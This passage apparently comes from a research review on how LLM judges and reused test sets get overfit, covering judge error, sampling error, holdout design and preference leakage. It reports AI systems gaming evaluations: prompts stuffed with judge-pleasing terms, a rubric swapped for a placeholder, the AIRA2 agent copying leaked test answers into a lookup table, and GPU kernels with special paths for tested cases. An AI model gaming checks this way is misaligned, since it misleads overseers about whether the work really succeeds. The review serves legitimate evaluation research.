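The judge's reports sometimes caused the errors. In one example, the model had correctly put a section label in an ordinary cell. The judge reported that this obscured the table's structure, and the model turned the label into a merged heading. But when the model received only a general request to improve, without the judge's comments, the average loss was the same on the 99 tables that could be compared. The model tended to rewrite sound tables in its preferred style. The share of severe losses on the company tables fell from 3.6% to 0.8% when the model was instructed to keep the structure unless the picture clearly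 contradicted it.

The revisions produced some better tables, but the judge could not identify them. When two versions differed, it gave them equal scores 49% of the time on the first dataset and 38% on the second. On the company tables, choosing the version the judge scored highest gave worse results than keeping the first version. The reference tables may be part of the problem, because they follow formatting conventions that a sensible reader could dispute.

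The average loss is uncertain because it did not recur in later reruns of the general request to improve. Results also varied with the generator. In small tests with other models, one that started out weak gained about nine points and one that started out strong lost about six. A model with more mistakes to correct can gain more from another attempt, whatever the judge contributes.

*Vibe Patenting* includes the same kind of control for patent drafting, a task without exact answers. When the model was set to use little reasoning and revised its drafts with the judge's report, their scores rose from 5.43 to 6.71 on the judge's ten-point scale over four rounds. Without the report, the scores reached 6.33, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on it. With more reasoning, the scores rose from 6.26 to 7.18 with the report and to 6.73 without it.

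It is much less clear whether the drafts became better patents. A patent attorney marked 22 of them, and the judge's overall marks correlated with the attorney's at 0.72 but averaged 1.85 points higher. The two agreed mainly on the figures (0.83) and the completeness of the technical disclosure (0.62). The correlation was only 0.10 for the strength of the legal claims and 0.04 for how well the patent would survive examination. The study doesn't report the attorney's marks by round. The judge's advice may well have improved the figures, but its marks are no evidence that four rounds of advice strengthened the claims.

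### Prompts tuned to a judge

In prompt optimization, the test sample is again part of the problem, because the score is an average over cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops on contract review, legal compliance and code quality.

In one of them, an agent flagged faulty contract clauses and explained its reasons, and an LLM judge compared the explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge tended to pass explanations that used certain standard terms. The optimizer exploited this by instructing the agent to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses. The rise was purely judge error, and it would very probably have carried over to new contracts, because the judge rewarded the wording wherever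 it appeared.

The program that processes the judge's replies can also be at fault. Wahi used another optimizer to improve the instructions of an LLM that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The LLM's replies then no longer contained ratings, so the scoring program filled in a 3 each time. Because the human ratings were mostly near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimizer selected the placeholder over the rubric.

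Sampling error shows up most clearly in Wahi's attempt to align this code judge with reference ratings. A prompt tuned on a small set of code directories agreed with the ratings 80% of the time on that set, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. Wahi gives the size of the tuning set as 15 in one place and 10 in another. If it was 15, a prompt with a true agreement of 51.9% would reach 80% by luck about one time in 40, and an optimizer that tries many prompts is more likely to find one that does.

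Wahi acknowledges a flaw in the comparison. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on their ratings rated the other 39. Some of the drop could therefore come from the change of rater.

Wahi also rewrote the judge's prompt over six rounds, testing each version on all 54 directories. Stricter definitions and special rules for known defects did not help, and agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. In the last round, Wahi had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after it, and agreement rose to 51.9%. Asking for reasons first is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is thin, since the gain over the previous round was only five directories in a single run.

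Not every optimized prompt overfitted. On the largest contract set, one optimization run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases it used and by 10.5 points on 19 cases it did not use. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement was general. But the 10.5-point gain amounts to two extra passes among the 19 cases. The same LLM judge also decided those passes, so better wording alone could have produced the same result.

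### A judge that solves the task first

One proposed defence is to have the judge solve the problem itself, then compare the candidate answer with its own. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that a judge working this way accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. In the same study, training a model on the scores of three ordinary judges led them to accept far more of its wrong answers but did not make the model more accurate.

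In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) found that none of the 24 relevant default judge settings in eight popular evaluation frameworks used this method. Gozel then tested an ordinary setting in a twelve-round search. In each round, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight solutions to a small programming task. Visible tests determined half of each solution's score, and an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, determined the other half. The two best solutions served as examples for the next round. Hidden tests, which had no influence on the search, measured whether the solutions were correct.

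Gozel had set a rule in advance for which tasks to include, and it excluded all four. One was too easy for the generator, and the hidden tests for the other three were too coarse. Gozel called the rule a design error and reported every task anyway. That is better than dropping some of them, but the results are best read as detailed case studies.

Two tasks showed no problem, because the generator solved them correctly from the start. A third task was to merge overlapping ranges of numbers. In two runs with 96 solutions each, 90 and 93 solutions got at least 0.8 from the judge but failed the hidden tests. By the last round, the average score was about 0.97, but the solutions passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks. The code wrongly merged the range from 1 to 2 with the range from 3 to 4. The judge correctly described what the faulty line did, but gave it as a reason for full marks.

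This gap was present in the first round, before the search had selected anything. Sonnet and Opus evidently misunderstood the task in the same way, and no visible test would have exposed the mistake. Selection then preserved the mistake. Each reply carried only about five bits, enough to choose two solutions from a batch of eight. Shorter replies would not have prevented an error that the generator and judge shared from the start.

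When Opus had to write its own solution first, the gap disappeared in both runs. Its solution happened to be correct, but in a separate check Opus solved the task in only one of three attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper judge, solved it in all three attempts. Used in the ordinary way, Haiku accepted only four bad solutions out of 96.

On the fourth task, reading durations from text, having the judge solve the task first made the problem worse. With the ordinary judge, the two searches produced 37 and 41 solutions that scored well but failed the hidden tests, though both ended with correct code. When the judge solved the task first, those numbers rose to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution was wrong, and one search ended with exactly the same hidden-test result as that solution, 0.667, despite a score of 0.99. The other search reached 0.958 on the hidden tests.

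Gozel advises having the judge attempt the tasks beforehand and checking its answers with tests it has never seen. This cost about 15 pence for the larger judge. The check gives fair warning when the judge fails every time, as both judges did on durations. Three attempts are too few to settle doubtful cases, since Opus failed two out of three on the ranges and the defence still worked.

### When the score and the quality parted

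In most of these experiments, the damage or the gap appeared in the first round, so a cap on the number of rounds would have limited later losses but not prevented the main one. Sampling error is the most likely explanation only for Wahi's tuning of the code judge, which is also the only case where the researcher compared results on a small reused sample with those on a larger set. No study varied the number of test cases, so none measures how quickly repeated feedback erodes a sample's value as an independent check.

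| Study | Rounds | Reply | When score and target parted | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, mathematics | 2 | The model's own review | Accuracy fell from round 1 | Judge error: the model could not recognise right answers |
| Pan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 5 | Marks and comments | Early for most criteria; overall human marks fell in round 5 | Judge error that came from the shared dialogue |
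| *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, instructions | 3 | List of faults from an uninformed judge | Round 1, then a little more each round | Judge error from missing information |
| *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, mathematics | 1 | Only a request to revise | Accuracy fell in round 1 | Damage from revising, with no judge |
| *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* | 7 | Score and list of errors | Accuracy fell from round 1 on one dataset; no average loss on the other | Damage from revising, which the judge failed to detect |
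| *Vibe Patenting* | 4 | Marks and a written report | Unknown, for lack of attorney marks by round | Unknown; judge error is large on some criteria |
| Wahi, contract explanations | Not stated | Pass or fail on each explanation | By the end, when the score had more than tripled | Judge error: favoured wording |
| Wahi, tuning the code judge | Not stated | Agreement with reference ratings | On moving from the tuning set to all 54 cases | Sampling error, perhaps with a change of rater |
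| Gozel, number ranges | 12 | Choice of the two best solutions | Round 1 | Judge error that the generator shared |
| Gozel, durations, judge solves first | 12 | Choice of the two best solutions | One run still wrong in round 12, the other nearly recovered | Judge error: the judge's own solution was wrong |

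## Why some long searches overfit their evaluator and others do not

For almost ten years, researchers tuned image classifiers on the same two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small pictures) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). According to worst-case theory, this much feedback could have badly inflated the best scores.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to check whether models had overfit the existing ones. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, and repeated the original labelling procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

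Newer models tended to lose less accuracy on the new tests than older ones did. Overfitting should have produced the opposite pattern, because the newer models had gone through more rounds of tuning. On CIFAR-10, a model that scored 93.0% on the old test scored 84.9% on the new one, while a model that scored 97.1% on the old test scored 93.0% on the new one, so the gap between them grew from about four points to eight. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either benchmark.

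Recht and colleagues think the images in the new ImageNet test were slightly harder. They asked paid workers whether each picture matched its label, then built three versions of the test. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version whose pictures workers had accepted 73% of the time, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 2.1 points higher at 93%. Small choices in building a test can therefore change scores more than years of progress do. But workers accepted the original pictures 71% of the time, so the version with the largest drop was the closest to the original in acceptance rate, and something else must have changed.

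Recht and colleagues point out one gap in the experiment. If reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking would be the same. Ruling this out requires a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first.

Kaggle usually splits a contest's test set at random into a public part, used for the leaderboard, and a private part, used for the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared scores on the two parts in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little or no overfitting. Even among the top submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the effect was typically below one point of accuracy. Contests with larger gaps usually had a tiny test set or a split that was not random. In a contest on brain recordings, for example,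 the organisers had split the data by person.

Contestants can overfit a public leaderboard if they try. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in Kaggle's Higgs boson contest that adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team ranked first on the public leaderboard but eighth in the final ranking. A fall in rank alone is weak evidence of overfitting, since chance can reorder nearly tied entrants, but this team's public score also had a sharp peak that its private score lacked. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows large gaps between public and private scores in other contests.

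### Three explanations for the missing overfitting

Some long searches may overfit less because the models they compare resemble each other. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and on a share q of the n test cases one is right and the other wrong. The cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores, so that difference has a standard deviation of √(q/n). With 10,000 cases, two models that are each 75% accurate and whose errors are independent differ on about 37.5% of the cases, and the standard deviation is 0.61 percentage points. If they differ on only 15% of the cases, it falls to 0.39 points, so a developer who picks the model with the higher score is selecting less for luck.

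Similarity between models doesn't prevent progress, because two models that agree on 85% of cases can still be 15 points apart in accuracy. Mania and colleagues add that image models have become more alike as they have become more accurate, and that both trends keep a test set useful for longer. Why the models are so similar remains an open question.

The number of classes may also matter. Feldman and colleagues proved that a test set with more classes is harder to overfit, which helps explain why ImageNet shows little overfitting. This is a weaker explanation for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and it does not apply to the Kaggle contests that had only two.

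The remaining explanation is that developers use only a small part of the feedback they get. Blum and Hardt suggested that developers mostly check whether a new version beats the best one so far, as the Ladder does. Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt studied analysts who give most weight to recent results or stay close to their first ideas. The behavior of these analysts falls somewhere between a fixed plan and a worst-case attack. Recht and colleagues note that the usual methods also restrict the candidates. Developers test only models trained by a standard procedure on the standard training data, and the attacks described earlier need candidates that this procedure would never produce. The experiments by Recht and colleagues gave them little reason to prefer one explanation over another.

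### Tuning on the test set deliberately

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. Textbooks tell developers to choose them on a validation set and use the test set only for the final score. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured what happens when developers choose hyperparameters on the test set instead.

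For the experiment, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models across five benchmarks, with eight model designs on each. For each design, they split the data at random 30 times and trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings on each split. They then picked the best model from each split once by validation score and once by test score, and compared the test scores of the two picks.

Choosing models on the test set inflated the score for every design on every benchmark, but not by much. Average inflation was 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 to 1.6 points on a small synthetic benchmark, and 1.0 to 1.6 points on a language task with about 4,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, choosing with the test set and choosing without it led to the same model almost half the time, because one set of settings was clearly the best. Both methods ranked the designs in the same order on three benchmarks. On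 the other two, one pair of adjacent designs swapped places.

Fregonara and colleagues also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the new images that Recht's group had collected. On those images, the models picked using the test set did not outperform the others by more than chance variation, as one would expect if the extra gain was luck.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should openly report tuning on the test set rather than hide it. Their results support this for comparisons in which everyone tunes in the same way, but they are weaker evidence about long searches. The 30 settings were drawn at random, so no choice of setting depended on earlier scores, and picking the best of them is the mildest form of reuse. The paper acknowledges that a search that learns from its scores could do more damage, and that its figures leave out the damage that builds up when many groups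 reuse one test for years. Bertran and colleagues cite a large reanalysis of automated searches for settings, which found that overfitting was usually mild but sometimes bad enough to leave developers worse off than with the defaults.

### Research agents whose discoveries fit in 32 tokens

Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang suggested in 2021 that overfitting should depend on the length of the shortest description from which an informed colleague could rebuild the final model. A researcher may read thousands of scores, but if the result is a familiar design with a few good settings, it can contain very little information about the test set. This idea is hard to test on people, because they can't forget what they have seen. Bertran and colleagues tested it on AI agents, which can start again with no memory.

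Bertran and colleagues used eight datasets: census records, synthetic gene data, film reviews, two image classification tasks, image generation, language modelling and a reward model. On each, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus edited a training program, trained a model, received its score on a validation set, and tried again, for up to several hundred rounds. The agent never saw the validation examples. The researchers also scored the models on a holdout set of the same size and did not show the agent the results. The two scores stayed close together on all eight datasets, so there was no visible overfitting.

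Bertran and colleagues then gave the record of each search to a second agent, which summarized it in at most 32 tokens. A third agent had to rebuild the model from only this summary and the training data. The summaries were mostly lists of standard choices. For example, one for the film reviews, written under a 64-token limit in another version of the test, named a well-known language model, an optimizer, and a handful of settings. The researchers tested the best model so far at 41 points in the searches, and in 38 cases the rebuilt model's validation score was less than 5% worse than the original's.

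The 5% margin is so generous that even a blank summary would have met it on the film reviews and the census data. On the film reviews, an agent with a blank summary reached 91.1% on the holdout set, while the best model in a later set of runs reached 94.3% on the validation set. The language modelling task is more convincing. The rebuilt models still performed well with 16-token summaries but were clearly worse with eight-token ones, which left out details such as the batch size.

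The compression test is evidence about how these agents work, but it does not guarantee a small error. With 5,000 cases, the description-length bound for a 32-token summary allows an error of 19 points.

The guarantee came from limiting the feedback the searching agent received. Bertran and colleagues repeated the searches with their one-bit version of the Ladder, which never reports a score and counts any improvement, however small. Each search ended after 50 rounds or at the seventh improvement, whichever came first.

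The first model always counts as an improvement. By the j-th improvement, then, the agent's history depends only on where the other j − 1 fell among the remaining 49 rounds, which leaves C(49, j − 1) possibilities. Bertran and colleagues divided a failure probability of 5% equally among the seven improvements, so the margin of error is

√( ln(2 × 7 × C(49, j − 1) / 0.05) / 2n )

With 5,000 cases, the bound is 2.4 points at the first improvement, 3.9 at the fourth and 4.7 at the seventh. Developers have to fix both limits before the search, because choosing them afterwards to get a better figure would invalidate the bound.

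A sharper version gives narrower margins because very high and very low accuracies vary less by chance. For a CIFAR-10 model with 94% accuracy, the margin shrinks from 4.7 points in both directions to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. On the five classification datasets, the validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points, well within the margins.

On all eight datasets, agents that received only one bit of feedback per round produced models that did as well on the holdout set as those from searches with full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues think this is because the agents were mostly choosing between quite different approaches, whose effects were large enough to show up in yes-or-no feedback.

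### When the agents could read the test

To check that their method would detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues then tried to cause it. They told the agents that their sole objective was to maximize the validation score and placed the validation examples, with the answers, in the agents' workspace. On five datasets they also shrank the validation set, in the extreme case from 5,000 images to 200, and on some they added wrong labels that a model could memorize to raise its score.

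The agents trained their models on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Fresh agents then tried to rebuild all 102 models from 128-token summaries. Their rebuilds came within 5% of the original validation score for none of those 38 models, but for 58 of the other 64. A developer could therefore treat a failed rebuild as a warning sign of overfitting, though here it would also have flagged 6 models without that large a gap.

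This experiment tests the detector well, but it doesn't show that ordinary feedback becomes dangerous when an agent tries harder, because an agent that trains on the answers doesn't need to learn anything from its scores. Both techniques also assume that the validation set can influence the agent only through the feedback, which would be false if the underlying language model had memorized parts of a public dataset. Bertran and colleagues consider memorization unlikely, because the agents improved gradually and did worse with very short summaries, but they say that newly collected data would be a better check.

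### Searches that seemed to overfit

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) found that careless scoring caused much of the apparent overfitting in earlier research agents' long searches. Developers of those agents had reported that, as a search went on, the agents' own validation scores kept rising while their results on the real test peaked and then fell.

AIRA2, an agent system developed at Meta in March 2026, works on 30 past Kaggle contests. Earlier systems let each agent choose its own validation data and report its own score. AIRA2 instead divides the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final entry. A separate program scores the candidates and returns only the result to the agents.

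Removing this arrangement made a large difference. The table gives the average percentile rank, the share of the other contest entries that the agent would have beaten:

| Scoring | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden and the same for every candidate | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Chosen and reported by the agents | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The differences at 24 and 72 hours are 15.0 and 19.7 points (the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4). Standard errors are around four points, so the self-scored agents' slight fall after the first day could easily be due to chance. Their lack of progress over two more days of computing is a more reliable finding.

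Inconsistent scoring can stall a search. Suppose 100 candidates are all 80% accurate and each is scored on a different random sample of 1,000 cases. The luckiest will score about 83%. If the agent then finds a version that is truly 82% accurate, that version will usually score below the record and be discarded. When all candidates are scored on the same sample, an easy or hard sample shifts the scores of similar candidates by similar amounts, so the better one usually scores higher. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also saw cruder failures, in which a bug in the agent's own scoring code gave a perfect score and ruined the rest of the search.

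The ablation removed several safeguards together, so it doesn't separate the benefit of using the same cases for every candidate from that of taking the scoring away from the agents. A more direct check for overfitting compared two ways of choosing the final entry. Results on the real test kept improving even when the developers chose it using the data that had guided the whole search, and choosing it on the unused 10% was only marginally better. If the search had badly overfitted its scoring data, choosing on the unused data should have given much better results. Hambardzumyan and colleagues still expect that real overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing time.

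Hidden scoring did not stop the agents from looking for answers elsewhere. On a separate set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but a manual audit found problems with five of these. On a task about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original dataset, which included the test answers, and built a lookup table from it, though nobody had instructed it to cheat. It scored 100%, against a previous best of 78%.

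### Kernel searches that went wrong within 15 rounds

The searches in Gallego's experiments, published in August 2026, were much shorter and went wrong far more often. The task was to speed up kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The experiments covered 22 kinds of kernel, 10 for scientific computing and 12 for cryptography, and used three frontier models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

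Each search started from a working kernel. In every round, the model proposed a new version, and a test program ran it on three configurations (problem sizes or settings). The model then received the speed and a correctness verdict for each configuration, along with any error messages. A new version replaced the current one only if its overall score was better. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final kernel once on a fourth configuration not used in the search.

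In 53 of the searches, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the original on the three configurations. On the fourth configuration, 16 of these 53 kernels (30%) gave wrong results or were less than 5% faster. Ten of the 16 were slower than the original, and two gave wrong results.

Gallego describes four ways in which a kernel can fit the test instead of the task:

- **It has a fast path for the tested cases.** The kernel checks which configuration it is running and uses highly tuned code for the ones in the test, while everything else gets slow general code. One kernel ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the tested configurations and 10% slower on the new one. Nine of the 16 failures were of this kind.
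- **It is wrong where the test never looks.** The code for untested configurations contains a mistake, which no feedback could reveal. One such kernel was 36 times as fast in the test. There were two of these.
- **It has a special path for the final check.** Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the fourth configuration, and some models wrote code for it. These kernels passed the final check, so they count among the successes and the 30% is, if anything, too low.
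- **It relies on the statistics of the test data.** The kernel does not recognise any configuration, but its method suits data like those in the test. One was 6.9 times as fast on evenly spread data and only 2% faster when a few values were very common. There were three of these.

The other two failures were harmless. The fourth configuration already ran close to the hardware's limit, which left no room for improvement.

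A language model assigned these categories and Gallego reviewed them. A second model, which did not see the first one's answers, chose the same category for 15 of 21 kernels and agreed on 18 about whether the kernel had fitted the test at all. The failure rate is also uncertain. With 53 wins, its 95% interval runs from about 20% to 44%, and different models' attempts at the same kernel are not fully independent. Gallego repeated three of the searches. One gave the same harmless result, another again produced a kernel that was 11% slower on the new configuration, but for a different reason, and the third did not reproduce the original win.

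### What was different

The number of rounds clearly does not explain these results, since the shortest searches overfitted most.

| Experiment | Length | Reused test cases | What the generator received | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fregonara and colleagues | 30 random candidates | Varied by benchmark | Nothing until the final choice | About 0.1 to 1.6 points on three benchmarks |
| Bertran and colleagues, scores | Up to several hundred rounds | 5,000 to 50,000, or 5 million tokens of text | One score per round | None visible |
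| Bertran and colleagues, one bit | At most 50 rounds | The same | Better or not | At most 1.9 points in classification |
| Bertran and colleagues, full access | Not stated | 200 to 5,000, or 5 million tokens of text | The cases and their answers | More than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, hidden scoring | Up to 72 hours | A tenth of the labelled data | One score per candidate | Little |
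| Gallego | 10 to 15 rounds | 3 | Speed and correctness for each case | 16 of 53 wins failed on a new case, two of them harmlessly |

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers checked for overfitting. Kaggle, Bertran and colleagues, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared scores on cases drawn from the same random pool. Gallego's fourth configuration was deliberately different from the other three, so a kernel could fail on it without any of the sampling error that holdout theory describes. The old and new ImageNet images differed in a similar way. The failures still matter because the task descriptions asked for kernels that work on every configuration, but the 30% can't be compared directly with Kaggle's one point.

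Theory gives strong reasons to expect small test samples to be vulnerable, and the Kaggle contests with tiny test sets fit this. However, none of these experiments varied sample size alone. Bertran and colleagues' stress test combined smaller samples with access to the answers, and the agents exploited the data even on the three tasks whose samples stayed the same size. When Fregonara and colleagues repeated one experiment with larger samples, they also tripled the number of candidates, and both methods still picked the same model about half the time.

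A small sample can be a problem even if nobody exploits it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning-puzzle contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, and that they acknowledged a risk of overfitting. The bound for candidates fixed in advance gives 10,000 scores on 100 tasks a margin of error of 25 percentage points. The guarantee is even weaker when earlier scores guide later entries.

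The most important difference between the kernel searches and the others seems to be whether candidates can recognise the test cases. Kernels can run different code depending on their configuration, whereas an image classifier trained in the standard way has never seen the test images and has no comparable way to pick them out. But no experiment ran the same search with both recognisable and unrecognisable cases, so the evidence is a comparison across different tasks, together with Gallego's theorem that a generator can exploit cases it can tell apart.

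Gallego repeated the three tasks whose descriptions had revealed the configuration used in the final check, with and without that information. Four kernels had a special path for that configuration, and all four lost it when the description no longer mentioned the configuration. In one case, GPT-5.5's kernel fell from 2.3 to 0.68 times the original speed on that configuration. Overall, seven of nine kernels passed with the information and eight of nine without it. The experiment shows that models write special code for cases they know about, but it varied what they knew about the final check, not about the cases that guided the search.

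Bertran and colleagues varied the detail of the feedback by replacing a score with one bit while keeping the rest of the search the same. The agents found equally good models with one bit. This can't show that one-bit feedback prevents overfitting, because the agents with full scores didn't overfit either. Gallego's models received far more detail, including a separate speed for each configuration, which showed them where special treatment would help. It is unknown how much this detail contributed to overfitting. A kernel search that returned only "better" or "not better" would help to settle the question, and so would one with several hundred randomly drawn configurations.

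Only the stress test varied the wording of the instructions, and it always changed access to the answers at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. The other studies show that a search can overfit without aggressive instructions. Gallego did not ask any model to exploit the test, and one task description forbade building configuration values into the compiled code. The winning kernel stayed within that rule by reading the value at run time, and then switched to its special path.

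## Keeping part of the evaluation out of the feedback loop

Developers can give a generator all the feedback it can use and still get one trustworthy score if they randomly divide their test cases into three sets before development starts. The generator may learn anything about the first set, including the cases, the grades and the judge's comments. The developers use the second set only to choose among finished candidates. They then measure the chosen candidate on the third set, the reserve, and report that score. AIRA2's developers divided their data in much this way.

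The second set can't also supply the reported score, because the chosen candidate is likely to be one that those cases happened to favour. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured this *winner's curse* in a simulation with 500 cases and equally good candidates. The top score among three candidates was 1.5 points too high on average, and the top score among 50 was 4.0 points too high. In 94% of comparisons, a system that had tried 50 candidates reported a higher score than an identical system that had tried three.

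### How large a reserve has to be

If nothing about the reserve has influenced the chosen candidate, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of cases directly:

n = ln(2/β) / 2τ²

Getting a score within five points of the population score at 95% confidence requires 3.689/0.005, or 738 cases. A tolerance of ten points requires 185 cases, and a tolerance of two points requires 4,612.

Those 738 cases are enough for one candidate. If it misses the required score and the developers send the generator back to work, that failure is itself feedback, and the reserve has to be large enough to cover every candidate that could have reached it. How fast the required size grows depends on what happens after a pass:

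| Most candidates the reserve will check | Cases needed if checking stops at the first pass | Cases needed if checking continues after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 738 |
| 2 | 877 | 958 |
| 5 | 1,060 | 1,425 |
| 10 | 1,199 | 2,124 |
| 100 | 1,659 | 14,601 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 139,368 |

(All entries are for a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence.)

If checking continues regardless of the verdict, each further check requires 139 to 220 more cases. If it stops at the first passing verdict, the second check requires 139 more cases and the tenth only 21.

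### The Generic Holdout

The column of the table with the lower requirements follows a rule that *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposed for scientists searching data for a few true findings. The scientist may study one part of the data freely. To use the other part, they submit a hypothesis with a test and learn only whether it passed. They may try again after a failure but must stop after a fixed number of passes.

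Failures do little to weaken the holdout as an independent check. Suppose a scientist never consults the holdout and pretends that every hypothesis has failed. The resulting list of hypotheses does not depend on the holdout data. A scientist who does consult the holdout and receives a series of failures proposes the same hypotheses in the same order, up to the first pass, so the union bound for a list fixed in advance applies.

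Letting the scientist continue after a pass creates new branches. Nakkiran and Błasiok prove that if there are at most s tests and at most k passes, and each test has a probability of at most p of accepting a false hypothesis, the probability of accepting any false hypothesis is at most s^k × p. To keep the overall risk at 5% over 100 tests, p must be 0.0005 if the search stops at the first pass and 0.00000005 if it stops at the third. In terms of the table, allowing three passes instead of one raises the reserve from 1,659 cases to about 3,500.

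The rule is nearly the reverse of SparseValidate, which stops after a set number of failures. The rule suits a release test that most candidates fail, whereas Thresholdout would soon use up its budget if most candidates had overfitted the training data. The developers must fix both limits beforehand and see only the verdict. With a pass mark of 80% and a tolerance of five points, a pass means only that the population score is probably at least 75%.

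### Correcting the winner's score

Some developers have too few cases to set a third part aside permanently. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called SIREN that lets the same cases help with both the choice and the measurement, but never in the same calculation:

1. When the search is over, the developers freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. They take a pool of cases that the search did not use and split it at random into two halves.
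3. They score every shortlisted candidate on the first half and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
4. They score the candidates on the second half and compute the weighted average.
5. They repeat this with ten random splits and average the results.
6. To get a margin of error, they reweight the cases at random 2,000 times, allowing for each case's effect on both the weights and the scores.

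SIREN uses weights because picking a single winner makes the margin unreliable when two candidates are close. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as rarely as 89.8% of the time with a single winner, and at least 93.7% with weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions, using 11 open-weight models and two methods of prompt search. Across the four combinations of subject and method, the winner's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it.

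This comparison favors SIREN because the reference value assumes the developer picks a candidate at random according to SIREN's weights. At the setting used in these tests, those weights are nearly equal. Two candidates that score 70% and 60% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with the fresh-data score of what it was meant to estimate. The winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's estimate by 0.24. Most of the apparent inflation in the real tests therefore came from comparing the best candidate with something close to an average one. The inflation in the simulations is real, but a developer who intends to release the single best candidate can get a more direct answer from a third set of cases.

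### A reserve judge from another family

Scoring new cases with the same judge reveals sampling error but not judge error, because the judge overrates the same things in the new cases. To detect judge error, the held-out part of the evaluation needs an evaluator that doesn't make the same mistakes, such as a different model, human raters or a program that checks answers exactly.

A different model is the cheapest of these, but it may be related to the generator or the first judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied generators trained on another model's text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and Li and colleagues trained copies of two small models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting "students" against each other.

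Li and colleagues measured how far a student's win rate rose when the judge was its own teacher. Their index for GPT-4o and Gemini, with the smaller student model, was 23.6%. A student that won half its comparisons on average would, at that level, win about 62% when its teacher was the judge and 38% when the other model was. The index fell as the relationship became more distant:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage index |
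|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

However, the effect was almost zero between GPT-4o and Llama for both student models. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

The judges apparently did not recognise their students' answers, since their guesses about who wrote them were close to chance. But a small classifier trained to identify the student was right 82.4% of the time, so the students had learned distinctive patterns. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style or formatting, the index for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to between 9% and 10%. A developer therefore can't rule out leakage by asking the judge to identify the author.

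The index compares judges with each other, so it doesn't show which of them was right. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on comparisons that people had labelled. GPT-4 wrongly preferred its own students' answers 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them. Warning the judge in its instructions did not help, but a correction estimated from a separate set of cases reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

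*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favored candidates from their own model family even when they were not grading their own outputs. Controlling for how probable the judge's model found each answer removed about 61% of this preference. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model audited the judge's decisions, and an auditor from the judge's own family recovered only a fraction of the accuracy that the judge lost to misleading cues. The reserve judge should therefore come from a different family than the generator, the first judge and any model that produced the generator's training data. This does not remove the errors that leading models from different companies share.

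### Judges inside the systems they grade

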